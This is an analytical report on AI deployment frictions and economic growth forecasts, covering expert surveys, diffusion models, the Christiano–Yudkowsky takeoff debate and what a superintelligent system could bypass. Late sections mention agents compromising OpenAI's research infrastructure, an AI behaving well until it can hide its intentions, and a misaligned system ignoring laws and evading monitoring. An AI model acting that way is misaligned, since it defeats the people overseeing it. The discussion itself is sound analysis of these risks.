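Some models, such as Jones and Tonetti's, leave friction out altogether. Weak links can still keep growth slow in these models, so a forecast without friction isn't necessarily optimistic.

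### A survey that separates ability from use

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average, and only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished it.

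Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software | Robots and vehicles | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person about eight hours | Robots load dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Taxis drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
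| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Robots do housework in any home, faster than most people | 14.0% |

The other groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters were the most sceptical of rapid progress, at 12.6%, and the public the least, at 18.1%.

Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would adopt it. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could still hold back its use. A capability counted only if AI was about as cheap and reliable as a human professional, so anyone who expected slow growth in the rapid scenario must have had an obstacle other than high prices or frequent errors in mind.

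The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth. The "main" forecasts reflect everything the participants believed, including their doubts about AI progress.

| Group | 2025–29, main | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, main | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
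| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most government and private forecasters expect growth of about 2% a year in the near term, so the economists were already more optimistic than their profession usually is. They were also very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2045–49.

In their written explanations, economists most often said strong AI would raise growth so little because it would spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration, which would reduce growth regardless of AI. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Only some of these are deployment frictions, so the survey's gap between AI ability and economic growth overstates how much friction the economists expect.

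The near-term figures also have a timing problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends at the beginning of that year, so some of the rapid scenario's strongest systems might arrive too late to affect those figures.

The long-term figures are a better guide. They cover an economy 15 to 20 years after AI has surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the economists expect it to grow about as fast as the United States did in the 1990s. Karger and colleagues did not ask about growth in the 2030s, so the forecasts don't rule out a boom that began and ended in that decade. But the economists put median household income in 2050 at $100,000 in the rapid scenario and $93,175 in their main forecast, so most of them probably weren't imagining a huge boom, unless its benefits went almost entirely to the rich.

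Participants also forecast adoption directly, as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Economists were given a 2024 baseline of 3.35%. They expected 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or 24.2% and 62% with rapid progress. Superforecasters expected only 33% in 2050 even in the rapid scenario, in which AI had become better than people at most of their work two decades earlier.

### What the experts disagree about

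The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its abilities will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into parts:

- About 84% was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.
- About 16% was disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI ability.
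- About 0.3% was disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

The last figure is so small partly because the economists expect AI ability to have little effect on growth. Suppose two forecasters agree that rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.3%, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 35%. Their growth forecasts would differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If both believed that rapid progress would raise growth to 15%, their forecasts would differ by almost four points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people with more extreme expectations, few of whom took part.

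Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who both imagined "rapid progress" may have pictured AI with different abilities, since each scenario combined software with robots. Some of the 16% could therefore reflect hidden disagreement about what AI would be able to do.

Still, a second survey supports their main point. In February 2026 another panel answered some of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. Economists who think rapid progress is more likely apparently don't forecast much higher growth.

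This matters more now because AI has improved quickly since the survey. METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests that models have already passed the slow scenario's standard for software, four years early, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. An economist who keeps forecasting 2.5% as AI improves is implicitly assuming more friction, or stronger weak-link effects, than before.

### How diffusion changes the result

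Korinek and colleagues' September 2026 model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that sells Claude, has a separate number for adoption, called the diffusion share. It is the fraction of the work AI can affect that people actually do with AI. If AI can help review contracts and firms use it for four in ten, the diffusion share for that task is 40%.

They put the share at 10% in mid-2026. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms used it for few tasks and only some of the time, so the share of work had to be lower. The values for 2030 are assumptions, chosen to represent different possible futures:

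| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in total output | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The gains are relative to an economy without AI that grows at 2% a year. The productivity gain is approximately

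0.6 × (work AI can affect) × (diffusion share) × (gain per task)

where 0.6 is labour's share of national income and the gain per task is in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80). For the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%.

Output rises by more than productivity because machines take over work from people, and firms then invest in more machines. In the extreme scenario, the stock of equipment, buildings and other capital is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

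The simple formula's productivity gain is 20 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Diffusion contributes a factor of 3, the range of work AI can affect a factor of 2.5, and the gain per task a factor of about 2.7. Diffusion is the largest single factor, but the other two, which mostly reflect AI's ability, contribute more together.

In the model's fuller equations, slow adoption of very good AI raises output more than fast adoption of mediocre AI. With a diffusion share of 20% and everything else as in the extreme scenario, output would be about 12% higher in 2030 if displaced workers found new jobs at once. With the modest scenario's AI and a diffusion share of 60%, it would be about 5% higher.

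A second friction in the model is that workers change jobs slowly. Without it, output in the extreme scenario would rise by about 43% rather than 32%. Nearly 18% of workers from office and professional jobs are unemployed in that scenario.

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate except in its timing. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of work and that firms would use it for 23% of that, and he also estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7%. But he expected that gain to take ten years, while Korinek and colleagues' scenario reaches it by 2030.

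The model also helps to explain the economists' survey answers. They expected people to use generative AI in 10% of working hours by 2030, or 24% with rapid progress. Those figures are not far below the 12% and 30% of work done with AI in the substantial and extreme scenarios, though hours of use and completed tasks are different measures. Slow adoption alone therefore cannot explain why the economists forecast much lower growth than those scenarios. They must expect less benefit from each use, less new investment or a stronger drag on growth from other factors.

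One weakness is that the diffusion share doesn't change with AI's ability, even though better AI gives firms more reason to pay for integration, as the insurer example showed. The share also doesn't distinguish between an organisation that could use AI but hasn't and one whose work is too unusual for it. Someone who uses the model to predict the effects of better AI could therefore mistake a lack of ability for friction.

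### AI that improves itself before it spreads

Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, adoption by ordinary firms hardly affects how fast AI improves, because a leading lab uses its own systems to do AI research, and the better systems that result do more research. The lab's progress doesn't slow if a hospital takes five years to approve a diagnostic tool.

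The AI Futures Project's forecast does include delays inside the lab. At one point, 200,000 copies of an AI programmer speed up the lab's progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks. But the lab doesn't have to connect old software from other firms, and it wants its systems to succeed, so it is reasonable to assume less friction there than anywhere else.

The scenario becomes more doubtful when superintelligent systems start building factories and robots. The American and Chinese governments choose to remove friction by creating special economic zones where the usual permits and paperwork don't apply, because each fears falling behind the other.

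The Pentagon is a small-scale test of that assumption. Its leaders, citing competition, created a board to waive rules, but the department still didn't add ChatGPT to its AI portal until almost nine months after Gemini. So far the military has found it difficult to move fast even when it wants to, though a superintelligent system might give officials a much stronger reason to hurry.

### The record so far

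Past forecasts give some idea of who has been right. The forecasts below are well-known examples, not a random sample, and several came from people with products to sell or investors to reassure.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2016 | AI matches them on some tasks, but the number of American training places reached a record in 2025 | Too early |
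| Ford: self-driving cars in a commercial ride service by 2021 | 2016 | Argo AI, the developer it backed, closed in 2022 | Too early |
| Waymo: up to a million trips a day, with cars built in the first two years of production from 2020 | 2018 | About 250,000 paid trips a week in spring 2025 | Too early |
| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 2019 | A small service began in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car | Too early |
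| OpenAI staff: at most 100,000 ChatGPT users in the first week | 2022 | One million in five days | Too low |
| OpenAI: $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | 2022 | About $3.7 billion | Too low |
| OpenAI: one billion users during 2025 | 2024 | About 800 million a week in October 2025, 1.2 billion by September 2026 | Slightly too early |
| Anthropic's base case: $2.2 billion of revenue in 2025 and $12 billion in 2027 | Early 2025 | $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Too low |

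People predicting robotaxis and the end of a profession were too optimistic, while those predicting AI software sales were mostly too cautious. Karger and colleagues also asked participants to forecast the leading AI company's yearly recurring revenue at the end of 2026. The latest confirmed figure at the time was OpenAI's $10 billion, from June 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so even a forecast of a fivefold rise, to $50 billion, will probably be too low.

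### Was friction to blame?

If a forecast was wrong because it underestimated friction, then by the forecast date there should have been a working product that people could use but didn't. If no such product existed, the forecast overestimated what AI could do.

By this test, most of the early robotaxi forecasts were wrong about what the cars could do. In 2020 Tesla had no car that could safely carry passengers without a driver, so permits made no difference. Ford's partner also closed without a driverless service that could operate at scale.

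Waymo's robotaxis only partly support the claim that regulation delays AI. Waymo spent years obtaining permission in California, as described earlier. Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, but it still expanded slowly there. That suggests the cost of the cars and the difficulty of driving in new places held it back at least as much as the law did.

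Hinton's forecast was wrong about both the software's ability and the radiologist's job. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because software would soon read scans better than they could. Some programs matched radiologists within a few years, but typically for only one disease and one kind of image. They could also fail in new settings. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that software for detecting pneumonia often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not trained on.

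Even perfect software would not have done a radiologist's whole job. In a 2025 Works in Progress article, Deena Mousa cited a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. By the speed-up formula from the previous section, a radiologist would work about 1.6 times as fast if interpreting images became instant. Hospitals might use the time saved to scan more patients.

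Friction also played a part, because hospitals needed approved products, a way to pay for them and someone to take responsibility. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Following his advice would have had serious consequences, since a student who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist only around 2025.

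The revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low, and model ability may again explain much of the error. Anthropic's revenue rose as its models became far better at programming, an improvement its finance staff may not have expected in early 2025. But the staff also seem to have expected customers to buy more slowly than they did. Developers can install a coding agent in minutes and pay for it by card.

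AI revenue doesn't settle the argument about economic growth, however, because a company can double its AI spending in a month but take years to reorganise. Forecasters could therefore greatly underestimate AI sales and still be right about growth.

Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was roughly right about what AI could do but wrong about how quickly its use would spread. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. It was not true of the software industry as a whole, even though other developers could use much the same models.

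### Who gets friction wrong?

**AI companies and their founders** tend to underrate friction when they predict the replacement of whole jobs, or services in the physical world, within about five years. Medicine, driving and government benefits all involve approval requirements, liability and work that AI can't yet do. The extreme scenario's diffusion share of 60% by 2030 probably underrates friction too. It requires use to grow sixfold in three and a half years across all the office and professional work AI can affect, including in banks and hospitals. Use in programming might grow that fast, but in 2025 only 8% of the large American banks in Yu and colleagues' study had moved AI beyond pilots.

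**Forecasters of software sales** have tended to overestimate friction over one to three years, especially for products that an individual can start using without asking anyone. The modest scenario may also overestimate it. In that scenario, the diffusion share rises only from 10% to 20% by 2030, although OpenAI's business customers increased their output of AI text roughly fourfold in nine months. Those firms had already chosen to buy AI, so their growth overstates the pace elsewhere, but a doubling by 2030 still looks slow.

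Economists are probably about right to expect AI to have little effect on national growth over the next two or three years. Developers' output of code has grown much faster than their output of finished software, and most firms have barely started to reorganise. The main risk to this forecast is that AI's abilities keep improving faster than economists assumed, which would make AI worth the effort of adopting for many more firms.

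Their forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend as a judgement about friction. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, but motors couldn't redesign a factory or retrain its workers. AI in the rapid scenario could help with both, and would have had 15 to 20 years to do so. Growth might still be only 3.5% if a few essential tasks had to remain with people, or if voters decided to protect their jobs. An economist who expects growth that slow should argue for those limits directly, because a long delay between invention and use is no longer enough to explain it.

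## Which frictions would a superintelligent system escape?

Forecasts that base their delays on the history of electricity or the personal computer assume that AI will meet much the same obstacles however capable it becomes. In September 2021, the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated this assumption in a written exchange. They were discussing Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.

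### Growth by degrees, or all at once

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one, which should already be very valuable because developers try hard to make their systems useful. Deployment should also speed up gradually, since today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI would be fast, and AI of intermediate strength should take an intermediate time. His test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so the change would be obvious.

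Yudkowsky thinks AI probably won't cause an economic boom, because most of the delay in using new technology comes from regulation, reluctant organisations and politics. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. Better AI also can't build houses where building them is illegal. He therefore thinks more capable AI will bring little growth until some system is capable enough not to need anyone's permission. He expected growth of about 5% a year until then, followed by catastrophe rather than a boom. He suggests that the company responsible could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators wouldn't have approved it until a few years after the catastrophe.

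He is partly wrong about vaccines, because some of those years are spent finding out whether the vaccine works. A system strong enough to ignore the regulator would still lack the trial results, and weak AI couldn't shorten the wait either.

Christiano replied that there is plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment, and that the whole world is unlikely to refuse. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. So even on his view, friction could make the change more abrupt.

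Some arithmetic supports Yudkowsky on blocked industries. It again assumes that AI never improves housing, energy, transport and health, and that workers stay in their industries. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output could still double in four years, but output in the other industries would have to grow to 4.3 times its original level, or by 44% a year. At 0.3, total output could never double, however much the other industries produced, so AI could transform most industries and still fail Christiano's test.

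Events since 2021 fit parts of both arguments. Christiano guessed that sales of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most $320 million after five years. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so sales of AI for coding have almost certainly grown much faster than that. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would pick a relatively unregulated industry such as coding, and AI has spread furthest there. But the revenue came over several years and many model releases, much as Christiano expected. Overall economic growth has been ordinary so far, which is consistent with both views.

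### Output as a warning sign

If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who watches growth figures for a warning will not get one. Kokotajlo made a fuller case for this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* in December 2020, more than four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. He argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, is what matters for safety. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow after different delays.

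Faster growth requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Companies also have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would be useless for most of this but might still have great political influence. Suppose that AI able to speed up the economy arrives in 2030 and takes five years to spread, while a more dangerous ability arrives in 2032 and leads to a loss of control within a year. The loss of control would come in 2033, two years before growth picked up. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, growth goes from 3% a year to 300% with no period at 30% in between.

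Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth accelerated only in the nineteenth century. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. His argument requires only that the two delays can differ, which seems hard to deny.

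Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which depends more on people's decisions about deployment. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that the world could have very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich if governments keep AI out of housing and medicine. Tests of what AI can do, and records of how much research it does inside the labs, should therefore give earlier warning than national accounts.

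### What intelligence can't speed up

Extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, applies this reasoning to intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and lists what might hold them back:

- **The speed of the outside world:** cells, animals and hardware work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
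- **Missing data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans:** these include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws:** a chip can hold only so many transistors, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

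Extra intelligence may do little to improve forecasts of a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise give only about ten more days of useful prediction. Markets and organisations may not be chaotic in this strict sense, but even a superintelligent system would probably have to try out some plans to see whether they worked.

Amodei expects the limits to be tightest at first and loosen as AI finds ways around them. It might develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Cowen co-founded, gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections and existing institutions and laws.

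### The frictions compared

Amodei's list covers everything that limits intelligence, including limits on research. The next table covers deployment frictions and assumes a superintelligent system that obeys the law.

| Friction | What greater ability changes | What still takes time | Delay compared with a weak system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration cost | The system does most of the fitting itself | Granting access, settling who is responsible | Much shorter |
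| Organisational inertia | New firms can compete with very few staff | Winning customers, reforming public agencies | Shorter in open markets, similar in government |
| Trust and error costs | Errors become rarer | Building up a record, checking work that people can't follow | Shorter where checking is cheap, possibly longer elsewhere |
| Physical experiments | Fewer and better-chosen experiments | Each experiment | Somewhat shorter |
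| Legal permission | Better applications, more use of legal alternatives | The authority's decision | Similar, unless the rules change |

Integration costs should fall the most, because much of the money pays for skilled thinking. There are early signs of this at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that staff considered coding agents very good at fixing problems with internal research software. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with such problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff build these agents, so other organisations will probably see the benefit later.

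The rest of the cost is the time people spend deciding which records the system may see and who is responsible for its mistakes. If three-quarters of the insurers' $600,000 in the earlier example was technical work, and a superintelligent system did all of it for free, $150,000 would remain. The small insurer would still need seven years to recover that from claims alone, though a system that could also run the rest of the business would pay for itself much sooner. Managers may also take longer to grant access, since a more capable system can do more damage with the same access.

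A superintelligent system could plan a company's reorganisation in detail, but managers would have to approve it, including those whose jobs it removed. Competition offers a way around them. If a handful of people with AI can run an insurer, new firms will try it, and old ones will have to change or lose customers. A firm with 1% of a market that doubled its share every year would need almost six years to pass half. That is much faster than factories' switch to electric motors, but slow compared with AI progress. The shift could be quicker in software, where customers can switch in an afternoon, and slower in banking. Courts and benefits offices would not face this pressure, because competitors can't replace them.

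### Why trust takes so many cases

Greater ability should make errors rarer, but it does much less to shorten the time people need to confirm that they are rare. If p is the chance of a serious error in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, an observer needs to see about 3/p cases without an error, because a system with an error rate of p would have only a 5% chance of producing such a run. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without one.

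An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would have that evidence in about seven months. A hospital that does 500 operations a year would need 60 years, but 100 such hospitals using the same version and pooling their records would also need only about seven months. Even a perfect system would need about 30,000 cases, unless people already had other reasons to trust it.

People don't need a track record when they can check the work directly. A computer can verify a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. Advice about surgery or business strategy can't be checked this way, and a superintelligent system's reasons may be harder to follow than a weak system's.

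A long record of good behaviour also can't settle whether a strong system is safe to trust. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its intentions would have good reason to behave well until it could hide all of them. If so, 30,000 clean cases are evidence of how it behaves while people can still correct it, but may be poor evidence of how it behaves afterwards. Distrust could therefore become a larger friction as AI improves, and that distrust would be reasonable.

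### Experiments and permission

The length of a research project is roughly the number of experiments that must run in sequence multiplied by the time each takes. Suppose a new battery needs six three-month rounds of testing. If better predictions cut this to two rounds, the work takes six months instead of 18, although no test runs any faster.

Amodei thinks such gains could be very large in biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from an immune mechanism in bacteria that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. He concludes that a lack of insight caused the delay, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. But CRISPR is a famous success, and researchers may have needed part of those 25 years to do other biology first, so a typical discovery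 might speed up less.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also doubts that learning from the real world has to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had given the example of self-driving cars, which took two decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's 2025 reply, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because the software needed so much data, and better AI could need less.

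That is a good objection about learning, but proving that a driver is safe is a different problem. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a new driving system would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be confident that it was at least as safe as the current average. Teenagers get a licence after a short test because examiners already know how people who pass it tend to drive. Evidence about injuries builds up sooner because injuries are more common.

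Legal permission is the friction that greater ability would reduce least. A licensing board that accepts only people would reject a superintelligent system just as it would a chatbot. The system could write an excellent application, find a use that the law already allows or suggest a country with lighter rules. It could also help officials process applications faster. Otherwise, lawmakers would have to change the rules. If they don't, the delay will last as long as before but do more harm, because people will be waiting for something more useful.

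### Do the fastest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing a sepsis tool, and that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of deployment. It expects the most important adopters to be the AI labs, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military.

As evidence that people won't wait for their institutions, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures could be right, because the questions differ. The question about second opinions is closer to the kind of use that medical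 regulators worry about.

The fastest adopters matter most for some effects of AI but not for others. If one hospital in a hundred adopts an excellent diagnostic system, only about 1% of patients benefit, so the gain in public health depends on what most hospitals do. But if one lab uses AI to build a much better model, everyone may eventually be able to buy it. One organisation can also gain a military advantage or cause a serious accident. The AI Futures Project's argument is strong when applied to AI research and risk, but much weaker when applied to improving hospitals or making houses cheaper.

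The labs are the best place to test the argument, because they face little regulation and their staff understand the tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, reported how often the company's agents finished the work that researchers gave them. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

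The time saved depends heavily on how long people spend giving instructions and checking the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and that the researcher has to do all of it whenever the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Speed-up with 20 minutes of instructions and checking | Speed-up with one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March average) | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 25% (code that serves models) | 1.16 | 0.92 |
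| 46% (October average) | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 9 | 3 |

If checking took an hour, an agent with March's success rate would have slowed the researcher down. The real gains may be larger than those in the table, since failed attempts are often partly useful and researchers run several agents at once. But researchers probably prefer to delegate tasks they expect to go well, so the 46% doesn't apply to their whole job.

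The result also looks modest beside the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that even in an AI lab, much of the work depends on context that METR's self-contained tasks leave out.

### Friction inside the lab

OpenAI is an extreme adopter. It put its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. In mid-August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 working days of work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June.

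But people still limit the pace. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments also need computing power, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

Some of the friction came from the agents' growing abilities. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it added security rules for its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's computing power for this kind of training fell by a further 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the rules slowed work on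 Astra but did little to reduce the lab's total use of computing power.

These figures are consistent with the view of the AI Futures Project, which also expects bottlenecks inside the lab before progress becomes very fast. A success rate that doubles in seven months would fit the early part of such a process, but it would also fit agents taking over the easier tasks and soon getting stuck on the hard ones. Over the next year, agents' success at serving code and the amount of planning that researchers hand over to them would help to show which is happening.

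### Limits outside the system

In a September 2025 reply in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They apply this to building powerful AI as well as deploying it, so they don't think the speed of research inside a lab settles which frictions a superintelligent system would escape.

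They add that earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of work that were easy to speed up, and that the remaining parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, neither client is better off. A superintelligent system on each side could make this worse.

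The AI Futures Project expects labs with superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, an official who can resist a skilled lobbyist can also resist an AI. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Much of this disagreement about friction is therefore about how capable AI can become.

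The AI Futures Project's conclusion requires AI to keep improving itself without running short of computing power or experimental results. It also requires the slow institutions either to step aside or to matter little. A government might well make exceptions for a system that could win a war, but the Pentagon's experience with chatbots suggests that even those exceptions would take time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that institutions will keep their rules when the reward for dropping them becomes enormous, and that people can control the systems. They think control is not especially hard, and they say readers can coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument. Separating the two works for today's AI, but much less well for a superintelligent system, because an approval process slows a system only if the system obeys it or people can force it to obey. In a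 footnote, AI as Normal Technology concedes that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves repeated self-improvement.

If a superintelligent system obeys the law, the argument that these frictions would still slow its deployment seems stronger than the opposing argument in medicine, courts and public benefits, at least for the first several years. It is weaker in software and in the labs, where nobody needs a licence to use a better tool.

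### A system that doesn't wait

Amodei assumes that an aligned AI, one that reliably acts as its developers intend, would not want to break laws or harm people. He treats unaligned AI as a separate problem. Which frictions a system would escape depends largely on this distinction. A lawful system might solve integration problems quickly and then wait years for a licence. A misaligned system wouldn't wait, since a legal ban stops it only if someone can detect and prevent the violation. It also wouldn't need to persuade cautious managers or win over customers.

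Physical limits would apply to both aligned and misaligned systems. A misaligned system would still need computing power and energy, and it couldn't learn the result of a long experiment before the experiment ended. Restricted access and close monitoring would also slow it down if they worked. These measures slow down ordinary users too, so a company that removes them to speed up useful work may also remove its protection against a misaligned system.

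An obedient system can also be dangerous if its owner ignores the rules. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the 2021 exchange, raises the possibility that the owner of the first such AI bypasses the usual government channels. That AI might be perfectly aligned with its owner and still escape the frictions that protect everyone else.

Slow product approval offers little protection in either case. A medicines regulator controls which drugs a company may sell, not which AI systems a lab uses in its own research. The agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure in July 2026 were already running inside the company, where no product regulator had to approve them.

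## Do rules loosen or tighten as AI grows stronger?

The rules that delay AI today may change before superintelligent systems exist. Stronger AI is a reason to relax them, because slow approvals would delay greater benefits, but also a reason to add new ones, because mistakes and misuse become more dangerous.

### The cost of a year's delay

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI could raise that by 0.5%, delaying its use by a year would cost about $150 billion, or roughly $440 per person. If AI could raise it by 20%, the same delay would cost $6 trillion, or about $17,600 per person.

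These figures are upper limits, because no single rule keeps all AI out of use, and they leave out any harm that the delay prevents. But they suggest why a licensing rule that nobody fights today could face fierce opposition later. A company that expected to earn 1% of the benefit would lose $1.5 billion from a year's delay in the first case and $60 billion in the second.

Amodei told Patel that regulators in rich countries struggle to stop a product that is very profitable and clearly the best available. His example was sales of advanced chips to China, which continue even though he thinks almost everyone in Congress has reason to oppose them. He has campaigned against those sales, so he is not neutral on this example. He expects new medicines to be approved eventually, but fears a backlog in drug approvals as AI speeds up discovery. He would loosen the rules on AI's health benefits and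 tighten the law on safety and security.

Workers who lose their jobs may instead push for tighter rules. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed, and they would have a strong reason to vote for restrictions.

### Could governments hold AI back together?

Governments also compete with each other. A country that delays AI while a rival uses it loses income and perhaps military strength. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether regulation could still prevent "explosive growth", which they define as world output rising 30% in a year. Governments could limit large training runs, ban AI from work such as court cases, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers.

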